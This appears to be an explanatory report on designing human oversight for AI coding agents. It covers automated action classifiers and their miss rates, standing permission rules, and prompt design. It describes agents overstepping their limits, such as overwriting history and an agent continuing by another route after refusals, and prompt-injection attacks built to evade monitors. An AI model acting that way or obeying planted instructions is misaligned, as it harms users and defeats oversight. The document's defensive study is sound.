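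Each review has up to two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it wants to block, the model considers the same information again and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (of 10,000) | Real cases of overreach missed (of 52) | Invented data thefts missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
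| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the wrongful blocks but lets more overreach through. The 17% is about nine cases, so the true rate could easily be 10 percentage points higher or lower. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. One user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm. A team that never wants an agent to overwrite history should block the command outright.

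When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and has to look for a safer approach without trying to get around the block. A mistaken block therefore usually leads to one retry and doesn't interrupt anyone. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, control returns to the user, or the program stops if no user is present. If the classifier's server doesn't return a verdict, Claude Code blocks the action. Anthropic also designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, even if the user asks. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

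In the short coding session at the start, the engineer answered six prompts. In auto mode, the two edits to the login code would go ahead without review. The classifier would check the two test runs and the download and very probably allow them, at least if the project already listed the missing package. It should block the deletion, because "clean up old branches" doesn't specify which ones. The agent would then have to find another way or ask which branches the engineer meant. The engineer would therefore face at most one question, and it would concern the only risky action of the six.

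### Results from real sessions

The 89% detection rate in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands comes from a test environment, but the company also compared real manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026. All the sessions had been flagged for review by its safety systems and came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, at the level of deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Anthropic says the gap held at every level of severity it tested.

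This evidence is useful because it comes from real work, but it doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference. Users choose their mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if manual review is better.

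The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic didn't say what share of each mode's sessions its systems flagged. Suppose they flag 100 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in 6.3 manual sessions and 7.2 auto mode sessions per 100,000, making auto mode look slightly worse. These flagging rates are invented but plausible, because Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than it did under the old default, so a session may well contain more actions that could trigger a flag. If the systems instead flag a smaller share of auto mode sessions than manual ones, auto mode's advantage would be larger than the published figures suggest.

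A company could settle much of this by randomly assigning engineers to manual approval or auto mode for a few months, then comparing serious accidents per 1,000 tasks. Such accidents are rare, so the company would have to be large or count near misses as well.

Gusto found that roughly 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May 2026 included a block. This is weak support for Anthropic's conclusion that the classifier is useful, because the figure could be that high even if the agents never attempted anything dangerous. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 of them has about a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block. Gusto would learn more by checking a sample of the blocked actions and counting how many should have been blocked.

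### Automated reviewers in other products

Codex's Auto-review judges only requests to leave the sandbox, so its scope is narrower than that of Claude Code's classifier. It changes only who answers those requests, not the sandbox's limits, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the reviewer receives the planned action and recent context, and can approve even a high-risk action if the user has clearly authorised it. Trębacz and colleagues estimate that sessions with Auto-review stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval. The reviewer refused 99.3% of invented attacks that used hostile text to run code, steal secrets or upload data. The refusal rate fell to 90.2% when the test included destructive deletions and data tampering, though OpenAI's researchers thought many of the missed cases weren't serious enough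 to refuse.

Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, built a simpler system than auto mode and shelved it when auto mode came out. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person through Slack. With this design, an agent that takes 600 actions a day would still produce 60 questions. Anthropic's and OpenAI's reviewers interrupt people far less because they mostly send a refusal back to the agent.

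An outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested both commercial products for Anthropic in July 2026. It hid hostile instructions in material the agents read and tried each of 72 scenarios ten times.

| Model and product | Attacks that succeeded without automated review | Attacks that succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

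Claude Code did better, but mostly because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack even without its classifier. The Codex row is more informative about automated review. With Auto-review, 69% fewer attacks succeeded against the same model, though some of that drop may come from the sandbox, which OpenAI's Full Access mode also removes. Anthropic paid for the test, Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. Trajectory Labs also delivered the attacks through a browser connection it built, so the test left out the safeguards in each company's browser products.

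### Objections to automated review

Automated reviewers still miss attacks, and some attacks may be nearly impossible to recognise from the command. Willison imagines a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before it runs the tests. The command looks like routine setup but runs a program that steals all the data it can reach. Willison doesn't see how any version of auto mode could prevent this.

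Anthropic hired the safety company Apollo Research to look for more attacks that its classifier missed. After Apollo shared a set of successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The attacks were invented to get past the classifier, so these rates don't apply to everyday work.

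Designers can better address Willison's example by also using the earlier options. If the agent has no access to private data, the malicious package has none to steal, and if the sandbox blocks the network, the package can't send anything out. Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. The Frontier Model Forum reports a proposal that no agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An email assistant normally needs all three. A designer could limit it to messages from trusted senders or let it write only to approved addresses, though either limit would make it less useful.

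People also find a reviewer's decisions harder to predict than a sandbox's. A sandbox without network access refuses every connection, but a reviewer may allow a command in one conversation and refuse it in another because the users asked for different things. Trębacz and colleagues accept this unpredictability so that the reviewer can take the user's intentions into account, and they don't expect such systems ever to give firm guarantees. Giving a reason for each refusal helps somewhat. Kunsman told Vorwerck that when auto mode stopped him, it "made sense and explained why".

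An automated reviewer can also change without the customer doing anything. Auto mode's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026, and Anthropic now uses Sonnet 5 by default. An organisation that relies on automated review should keep a set of test actions with known right answers and rerun it after each change. It should also use fixed rules to block anything that must never happen, so that those cases don't depend on the reviewer's judgement.

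The remaining objection is that people who rarely review actions may lose the skill to do it when the software fails. Auto mode hands control back after repeated blocks, and someone who hasn't looked at a command all day will probably find it hard to take over. But manual approval may not have kept them in practice either, if they mostly approved by reflex.

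## Letting people set rules in advance

An overseer can also avoid prompts by setting rules in advance. If an agent reruns the same tests 18 times a day and each prompt takes 8 seconds, an engineer spends 48 minutes a month approving them. Writing a rule that allows the test command, and thinking about what else it would let through, might take two minutes. But a mistake in a rule recurs every time the rule applies, and the overseer sees no prompt that could reveal it.

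### Phone permissions at installation

On early Android phones, users had to approve a very broad standing rule for each app. Before installing it, they saw a list of what the app would be able to do, such as read contacts or send text messages, and had to accept the whole list or not install the app. Felt, Ha and colleagues, in *Android Permissions* (2012), surveyed 308 Android users and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones. About 17% of each group looked at the permissions during an installation. Ten of the 24 people whose attention the researchers could classify didn't know that the screen listed permissions.

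Reading the list didn't help much either. Only 8 of 302 people correctly answered three multiple-choice questions about what permissions meant. Many seem to have relied on the large category headings. The permission to place phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money", and while 30 people thought it let an app make calls, 27 thought it let the app charge their credit card. The researchers also asked the 25 people whether an app they already used could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine got it right, which is no better than guessing. To answer, a person had to know which of Android's 134 permissions the app lacked.

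Five of the 25 people could describe rejecting an app because of the permissions it requested, although two of them understood permissions very poorly. Felt and colleagues advised against letting people grant permissions one by one until people understood permissions better, because more choices would add complexity without adding control.

### Asking at the moment of use

A permission request makes more sense when the person can see what the app is doing, but apps make too many requests for a phone to ask every time. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues gave 36 people modified phones for a week and recorded 27 million requests for protected resources. Even the few types that security researchers thought deserved a prompt came up 213 times an hour per person. Afterwards, the participants looked at screenshots from their week and said they would have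 blocked 35% of the requests shown, most often because the app didn't seem to need the data.

Apple's phones, and later Android, settled on asking the first time an app wanted access to something and applying that answer from then on. The first answer thus becomes a rule for every later situation. In the 2015 study, three quarters of the requests came when the person had no sign that the app was running, so someone who let a map app use their location while looking for a street may also have let it track them on the way home without their noticing.

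A second field study, *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, tested how well that first answer predicts later ones. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues asked 131 people up to once a day whether they would have allowed a request that had just occurred. Asking on first use matched their answers 84% of the time, compared with 25% for asking at installation. A program that also considered the situation and the person's earlier answers reached 96.8%. Participants refused 60% of the requests, but their answers had no effect on the phone, which probably made refusing too easy.

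People refused much less when refusing could break an app. In *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021) followed 1,719 people in ten countries and regions for 30 days on their own phones. Participants denied 16.7% of permission requests overall. They denied 26.9% of the requests they hadn't expected and 12.2% of those they had, so people do respond to context when they get it. They also denied about half as many requests when the app gave an explanation, although an earlier study that Cao and colleagues cite found many such explanations to be wrong.

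### An experiment with self-written rules

In a preregistered experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan tested standing rules on an AI agent. The 113 participants, American adults who didn't work in software, each supervised an assistant through the same scripted day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for what the user had asked. The other 7 were overreach: calling the airport, buying travel insurance, buying a lounge pass, deleting an old work timesheet, reading bank transactions, reading private messages, and announcing the trip publicly.

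One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model reviewed the actions beforehand, allowed 8, and sent participants the other 10, which included all the overreach. Before the day began, people in the third group set four rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

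| | Approve each action | Automated review | Self-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time on oversight | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than the first group, with an uncertainty range of 8 to 32 points. They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review did, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

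The rules removed 7 prompts per person but saved only 13 seconds, which is well within the margin of error. Writing the four rules took about 31 seconds, and people with rules spent about a second longer on each prompt they did see. A second day like the first would take them about 98 seconds because the rules would already be written, so the saving should grow with use.

The rules blocked little because participants set most of them (114 of 140) to "ask", which left the decision for later. Of the 35 participants, 16 chose "ask" for all four categories.

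| Rule chosen | Number of rules | Overreach actions covered | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 114 | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Allow | 10 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 16 | 31 | 0 | 31 |

People therefore approved two thirds of the overreach that "ask" rules sent back to them, against 40% in the group that was asked to approve every action. The airport call inflates both figures because hardly anyone minded it, but without it the rates are still 61% and 32%. If people with rules had refused as often as the group asked about every action, their design would have blocked about 61% of overreach, slightly more than any of the three designs did.

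"Ask" was a reasonable choice for many participants. Before the task, they had judged two examples in each category. In 66 cases their two answers differed, and they chose "ask" in 53 of those. Somebody who wants the assistant to delete junk mail but not old records can't express that with a one-word rule. But 23 of the 35 also chose "ask" for private information. Every action in that category was overreach that day, so "never" would have had no downside, though they couldn't have known that in advance.

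### Why the rules might have weakened people's checks

The experiment doesn't show why people with rules approved so much. Their rules determined which prompts they saw, but that can't explain the whole result. The 39.6% covers all the overreach, including what the "never" rules blocked, and is still far below 59.6%.

People who had just written rules may have felt they had already been careful, or assumed that anything still reaching them had passed some check. Yan's experiment can't distinguish between such explanations because it compares three complete designs, which differed in when people decided, how many prompts they saw and how broad their decisions were.

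The study first assigned people at random, but too few ended up writing rules, so Yan later recruited more people for that group alone, and they may have differed from the other participants. In the original random sample, which had only 16 people in the rules group, that group and the group that approved every action still differed by 25 points, so the late recruits didn't create the result.

The simulated day is a more serious limit. No participant could lose money or have a private message read, and the session took about 11 minutes. Yan counted a $25 lounge pass as overreach because nobody had asked for it, but a traveller might like one once the assistant suggests it, so some approvals were just changes of mind. But when participants' rules sent back 56 actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take on its own initiative, they approved 24 of them. They also felt no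 less in control than the other groups, so a designer who relied on satisfaction surveys would have missed the problem.

### The rules that developers write

Developers make the opposite choice. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and that the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules exclude almost nothing. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any command and another 43% allow anything run by an interpreter such as Python. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. The share of users with an extremely broad rule is 48% if they cover all users, and about 24% if they cover only those with rules.

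Before auto mode became the default, 62% of users had either bypassed permission checks at least once or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions bypassed the checks from the start. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode. An engineer who leaves auto mode to check delicate work by hand may therefore get no automated review and no prompt before a Python command runs, because a rule written months earlier allows it.

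The two groups wrote their rules in very different circumstances, and neither was likely to produce good rules. Yan's participants had not yet seen any prompts, so choosing "ask" seemed to have no downside. A developer usually writes an "allow" rule after answering the same question many times, when the prompts are clearly annoying but any danger is still hypothetical.

### Repeated approval is poor evidence of preference

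A tool could spare people from writing rules by learning from their answers. But 20 approved pushes in a row are weak evidence that an engineer wants the next one allowed automatically. At Claude Code's 97% approval rate, a user with no opinion about pushes would still approve 20 in a row 54% of the time, if each answer were independent of the last.

*Let the Agent Do It?*, the study of software practitioners, gives reasons to doubt such a run. Its researchers interviewed 18 practitioners in mid-2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, a third said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve them by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but said "I stopped caring" as the requests kept looking similar. Another, with three hours to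 deliver something, planned to read nothing and just test the result. The survey respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and people tend to flatter themselves in such surveys, so the true shares are probably higher.

The practitioners' stated limits were much firmer than their approvals suggested. About 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% said they would never give it full administrative control of the machine. A system that learned only from approvals could give an agent both because someone had clicked "yes" in a hurry.

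In the phone study, a program predicted 96.8% of people's answers, which suggests that past decisions are good evidence when questions are rare. Participants answered at most one question a day, so they had little reason to click by reflex. An agent that asks 60 times a day collects worse data, and a program can accurately predict a tired person's "yes" even if the person gave it without thinking. Refusals are probably more informative, because few people refuse by reflex. A tool can still suggest a rule after a run of approvals, as Yan proposes, as long as the person sees what the rule covers and confirms it.

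### Choosing how many categories to offer

Felt and colleagues recommended cutting Android's list of 134 permissions to a number that users could remember, and using headings that each name a specific risk. Yan's four categories follow both recommendations fairly well, but each of the first three mixed actions the user wanted with actions the user didn't.

Adding the right condition to a category can separate wanted actions from unwanted ones. A rule that the assistant may message only people in the user's contacts would presumably have allowed the messages to the dinner host, the roommate and the colleague, and stopped both the public post and the call to the airport. A spending limit of $40, however, would have allowed both the $35 ride and the unwanted $25 lounge pass.

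Plain categories also need software that can identify which tools belong in them. Yan built a version in which a language model sorts tools by their descriptions, and tested it on 120 tools, many deliberately difficult. A simulated "never" rule missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4% of the tools it should have allowed. An absolute ban should therefore name the tool itself.

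### Keeping rules narrow

OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, narrows rules on the user's behalf. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, a user who chooses "always allow" for a Git commit allows other commits but not every Git command. This is a sensible compromise, but a similar rule for pushes would still allow the branch deletion in the short coding session. Commands that begin with the same two words, such as "git push", can have very different consequences, so the scope of a rule should depend on the harm an action can do.

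Anthropic says Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the new rule would allow. This keeps users from saving a rule from a prompt that is broader than it appears. They can still write broader rules by hand, and the figures above suggest that many do. In the practitioner study, 56% wanted finer controls, and 81% said they were more willing to grant access with clear limits, so people may also accept narrow rules more readily than designers expect.

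### Making rules expire

People seldom withdraw a permission they have granted. The rates that Cao and colleagues report imply that their participants used the settings menu to withdraw about one permission for every 26 they granted. Yet participants said they would have preferred a temporary grant 24% of the time. When Android 10 let people share their location only while an app was in use, two thirds of those who granted location access chose that option.

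According to an unofficial copy of Anthropic's *Configure permissions* page, choosing "don't ask again" for a file edit lasts until the session ends, but for a shell command it is permanent in that project. The shorter period would suit many commands too, because an engineer who allows deletions during a clean-up rarely means to allow them next month. For a routine action, expiry adds very few prompts. The test command from the start of this section would produce 360 prompts a month without a rule, but only one with a rule renewed monthly.

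Shared rules also go out of date. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) examined 6,145 configuration files for AI agents and found that 74% had two revisions or fewer, though some of the files may be new. Only 31 files stated explicit permissions, but that count misses rules that developers keep in personal files outside the shared project.

### Setting safe defaults

Yan concludes that "ask" is not a neutral compromise, and the results support this. If the designer had preset "never" for private information and everyone had left it there, the rules would have blocked 54% of overreach instead of 40%, without blocking any necessary action that day. But in ordinary life people sometimes want an assistant to read their messages, so the interface would need an easy way to make an exception for one task. If a designer offers "ask", the screen could estimate how many prompts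 a day that option will produce.

Defaults matter most when nobody is there to answer a permission request. If a program runs Claude Code without a person present and sets no permission mode, current versions deny any action that needs approval unless a rule or another configured check allows it. OpenCode also refuses in that situation. Claude Code's defaults also protect people who download someone else's project. According to Anthropic's documentation, a settings file inside a project can't start a session with the permission checks bypassed.

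### Leaving some rules to an administrator

An administrator can write rules without the pressure of fixing a failing test, and can consider harm to colleagues that an engineer may overlook. The practitioner survey gives a rough idea of which decisions to take away from individuals. Most respondents would never give an agent sensitive data or full control of the machine, so a company that forbids both will annoy fairly few people. Only 23% would never allow deletion, so a company-wide ban on deleting files would interrupt a lot of legitimate work and use up staff's compliance budget, and some would look for a tool without the ban.

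How firm a rule is depends on where it is stored. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes Claude Code permission settings that a team can keep with its code and distribute to all developers. According to Anthropic, team members can still override these shared project settings, so they suit conveniences such as allowing the test command. Prohibitions belong in the centrally managed settings for organisations.

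A prohibition may cover less than the user intended. One interviewee in "Let the Agent Do It?" refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and continued the task another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. The paper calls for tools that distinguish between forbidding an agent to read a password file and forbidding it to do anything that requires the password. Until tools can do that reliably, an administrator who wants the broader ban should keep the password off the machine where the agent runs.

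## Designing requests that people can judge

Some requests still need a person's answer after the designer has removed the needless ones and users have set their rules. In the short coding session, one is a request to delete branches on the server, at least if the deletion can't be undone. The engineer sees a command and two buttons. Browser makers have spent years measuring how much the look and wording of such a message can change what people do.

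### Experiments with browser warnings

In 2009, Sunshine and colleagues asked 100 people to look up information and interrupted them with SSL warnings. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues report in *Improving SSL Warnings* that between 55% and 100% of the participants ignored the warning, depending on its design and the website. Firefox's warning took several steps to dismiss, and some participants found it so complex that they asked to use another browser. Sunshine and colleagues suspected that the extra steps would work only until people learned how to get past the warning.

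Google then tested designs on people who were browsing as usual. In August 2013, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues showed Chrome users seven versions of the SSL warning and recorded 130,754 appearances (*Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*). Users clicked through Chrome's normal warning 67.9% of the time and a copy of Firefox's 56.1% of the time. Both groups were using Chrome, so the difference of 12 percentage points must come from the design.

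Most of the individual design changes had little effect. The click-through rate was 68.9% with a drawing of a policeman staring at the reader and 66.5% with a drawing of a criminal. Removing the human figure from the copy of Firefox's warning, or restyling the copy in Google's colours, changed the rate by less than half a percentage point. The copy also took two clicks to get past, but 98% of the people who made the first click made the second. A second "Are you sure?" button on an agent's permission prompt would probably have as little effect.

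For Chrome's next redesign, Google replaced the technical text with a plain sentence warning that attackers might be trying to steal information. It also made the safe button bright blue and put the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced", in small grey type. A 2014 experiment separated the effect of the wording from that of the design.

| Text | Design | People who turned back |
|---|---|---|
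| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new wording made a difference of about one percentage point, and the new design made a difference of about 26. After Google released the grey version to everyone, the share of people turning back rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% four months later, so novelty can't have been the main reason.

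### Obedience and understanding

Felt and colleagues also tested whether people understood the warnings, using 7,537 answers to one-question surveys. They asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email. With the new text, 49.2% chose "A hacker might read your email" over "Your computer might get malware", compared with 37.7% with the old text. Guessing would have given 50%. They also asked what a hacker might see if the warning appeared on a bank's website, and 18% answered correctly with either text. Most thought everything was at risk, including the documents on their own computer.

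The new warning therefore got far more people to do the safe thing without teaching them much about the danger. This is a decent result for a certificate warning, because leaving the page is usually safe and only a minor inconvenience. It would be a worse result for a permission prompt. If the software could determine that the safe answer was "no", it could block the action without a prompt. The prompt is needed because the answer depends on something the engineer knows, and a bright "No" button doesn't help the engineer work out the answer. The button mostly makes people refuse more requests, harmless ones as well as harmful ones.

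A designer should therefore measure how well people tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The sensitivity index d′ from the section on measurement does this, and it can be calculated from the results reported for the next group of experiments.

### Making people look at the part that matters

For *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues hired people online to review three games. The third game's website, which the researchers secretly ran, appeared to need new software, and 2,277 people saw a dialog with an option to install it. For half of the groups the publisher was "Microsoft Corporation", and for the other half it was "Miicr0s0ft Corporation". Some dialogs were designed to make people notice the publisher's name before they could install. One made them retype it. Another drew a yellow highlight from the "install" option to the name and kept the option disabled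 for five seconds. In a smaller experiment, people saw a request for access to either a website cookie or every file on the computer.

| Request | Design | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install software | Ordinary dialog | 39% | 37% | 0.06 |
| Install software | Highlight, 5-second delay | 69% | 40% | 0.73 |
| Install software | Retype the publisher | 68% | 40% | 0.70 |
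| Grant access | Ordinary dialog | 49% | 43% | 0.17 |
| Grant access | Highlight, 10-second delay | 81% | 76% | 0.16 |
| Grant access | Retype the permission | 93% | 77% | 0.74 |

With the ordinary dialogs, people hardly distinguished the two versions. Retyping helped in both experiments. With the ten-second delay, people refused more of the harmful requests, but they refused almost as many harmless ones, and their d′ was no better than with the ordinary dialog. They seem to have given up waiting. The groups in the second experiment that saw the new designs had only about 30 people each, so these figures are rough.

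Looking at the right field also doesn't guarantee a good decision. Of the 31 people who retyped the false publisher's name and installed the software anyway, 23 could later pick that name out of a list. In pilot tests, people who did this often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software.

In the same researchers' experiment with a repeated message, described earlier, only 14% of people with the ordinary dialog noticed at once when its text changed, compared with 74% of those who had to retype the line that later changed. *Harder to Ignore?*, a replication by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues the following year, found that repetition cut noticing to a third with the ordinary dialog and also reduced it with some of the designs that imposed a delay. Repetition made no difference with the two designs in which people had to interact with the text itself. Both experiments took only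 minutes and used a task with no security at stake, so nobody knows whether retyping would remain effective over months of work.

### Consent by habit, and number matching

Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell as evidence that people accept consent boxes by habit when the boxes look like familiar boilerplate. A coding agent's request to delete server branches usually has the same layout as its requests to run tests, so an engineer may approve it by habit too. Varying the appearance slowed habituation in the phone experiment described earlier, but a new colour doesn't show the engineer how this command differs from the others.

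Login systems have a neater solution called number matching, which works on the same principle as the code transfer that NIST now requires. The login screen shows a number, and the user must enter it in a phone app to approve the login. If an attacker starts the login, the number appears on the attacker's screen, so the user doesn't know what to enter.

A permission prompt can't simply copy this, because the engineer really did start the session. Typing a random number shown beside the "yes" button wouldn't show that the engineer had checked the request. The engineer should instead type the fact that the decision depends on, such as the name of the server. In the installation experiment, people retyped the one line that differed between the genuine software and the fake.

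### Commands that hide their effects

In *Your Attention Please*, the dialog always included a line with a clue that anyone who looked could find. Agent prompts often have no such line, and the command itself may not contain a clue either.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31 (about 11%) of its 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In one of its examples, a user asks Codex to replace the word "hello" in a file. The prompt shows a long shell script that checks whether the file exists, edits it and searches it for both words, but the only effect is to change one line. Short commands can be worse. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in that file, and the user can't see that code in the prompt, however carefully they read it. The reports come from public complaints and security disclosures, so they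 are weak evidence of how often prompts mislead people in ordinary use. Some of the 80 users who had let the agent act without asking may have done so because the prompts were uninformative.

To address this, the researchers built YoloFS, which lets the command run but keeps every file change in a separate layer. The user later reviews a list of the files added, changed or deleted and decides whether to keep the changes. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage themselves, and the user could still reject the remaining changes. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before it allows access to sensitive files. The request names the file, which is much easier to judge than the command that would read it.

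This works only for files on the user's machine, so a designer needs other ways to find out what other actions would do. Git, for instance, can do a trial run of a push, which lists what the push would change without changing anything.

### Harmless steps that complete a forbidden sequence

Even a full description of an action can leave out what makes it wrong. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name is unremarkable. To see the problem, a person has to connect the file to the step that created it and to the original instruction.

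The study compared four prompts for such requests. Each of the 80 volunteers used one prompt for 12 decisions. The last two prompts contained the same facts. One listed them in chronological order. The other put the user's instruction at the top and the exact action below it, and linked them with a statement of their combined effect, such as that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows". The d′ values are again calculated from the published counts.

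| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 1.26 |
| Exact details of the action added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 1.45 |
| User's instruction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 1.60 |
| Same facts, arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 1.77 |

Sensitivity rose at every step, so people weren't only becoming more willing to refuse. Most of the improvement came from giving them the facts. The benefit of arranging the facts is much less certain. After adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a range from about 20 points fewer to 4 points more. There was no benefit for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 with either prompt, perhaps because one sentence is too short to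 explain such a chain.

The participants read a consequence that the researchers knew was correct. In a real product, software has to work out the consequence, and the monitor that Hossain and colleagues built caught 89.2% of 120 test violations. When the monitor misses a violation, the person gets a clear, reassuring summary of a harmful action, which may be worse than a confusing summary. The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone, which cut the unsafe actions that one agent carried out from 52 in 120 runs to 6. So software good enough to write the summary can probably handle many of the decisions too. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people the cases where the monitor lacks evidence and telling them what is missing.

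### Warnings about a deceptive agent

An agent under an attacker's control may also deceive the person directly, for example by recommending a malicious software package. When Li and colleagues tested this, 8.6% of people who saw only a general notice at the start noticed something wrong. A reminder beside every answer raised the figure to 20.0%, and a dialog that interrupted people when the agent's output looked suspicious raised it to 25.0%. These figures overstate how many people noticed, because they include people who were unsure whether anything was unusual.

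The interruption helped most when the answer was easy to check. The share of people who noticed the deception rose from about 10% to 50% in a web search task, but only from 9% to 15% in an email task. Some of those who missed the deception trusted the agent more after seeing the warnings, because they took the warnings as a sign of a careful product. Hossain and colleagues cite another study in which a display helped people find an agent's errors faster but also gave them false confidence.

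In the paper by Li and colleagues, the method section says about 100 people saw each warning, but the results list groups of 183, 60 and 60. The difference between the reminder and the interruption is too small to rely on. It is safer to conclude that a warning works better if it comes with a quick way to check, and that even the best warning left three quarters of people unaware.

### Rewriting the sixth prompt

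In the short coding session, the engineer's last prompt might have looked like this:

> Run this command?
>
> `git branch -r | grep 'fix/' | sed 's|origin/||' | xargs git push origin --delete`
>
> Yes / No

The command lists the branches on the server, picks those with "fix/" in their names and deletes them. An engineer who reads it carefully can work that out but still won't know which branches it would remove. The prompt can be improved in five steps. The branch details are invented.

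1. State the effect. A trial run shows that the command would delete 14 branches, so the prompt should begin with "Delete 14 branches" and move the command to a link. The list has to come from Git and not from the agent, which may be wrong or under an attacker's influence. The software should also tie the approval to those 14 branches. Otherwise a colleague could create another branch that fits the pattern while the engineer is reading, and the command would delete that too.

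2. State the destination. "Origin" is Git's usual name for the server, and engineers see it so often that it no longer tells them much. "The shared server (payments project, 6 users)" makes it plain that other people are involved. Familiar names can also reassure people too much. In an online experiment that Felt, in *Improving Chrome's Security Warnings*, describes, 38% of people seem to have been willing to ignore a malware warning for a well-known site such as YouTube, compared with 5% for an unknown site.

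3. State whether the engineer can undo it. Eleven of the branches are already part of the main code, so recreating them is easy. The other three contain work that nobody has merged, and the prompt should name them, with the person who last changed each one and when. An engineer who sees that a colleague worked on a branch yesterday doesn't need any further warning.

4. Show how the action relates to the task. The prompt should quote the engineer's own instruction word for word. Hossain and colleagues' design also does this, and leaves the person to judge whether the action fits. The agent's explanation is better left out or placed behind a link, because it may be a persuasive argument for a mistake.

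5. Offer a safe alternative. The agent could delete only the merged branches on the engineer's laptop, which is what the engineer meant. Without this option, an engineer who refuses has to stop and explain what to do instead, and "yes" is the quickest way to get back to work. Google's bright blue button is a good model here, because choosing the laptop by mistake would do little harm. Deleting from the server should take more effort, so the engineer has to type the word that matters.

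The result might be:

> Delete 14 branches from the shared server (payments project, 6 users)?
>
> If you delete them, you can recreate 11 from the main code. The other 3 contain unmerged work that you could restore only from someone's local copy: fix/refunds (Ana, yesterday), fix/tax-id (Ben, Monday), fix/retry (Ana, May).
>
> You asked, "Fix the failing login test, then clean up old branches."
>
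> Delete only merged branches on this laptop / Refuse / Show the full list and the command
>
> To delete from the server, type "server".

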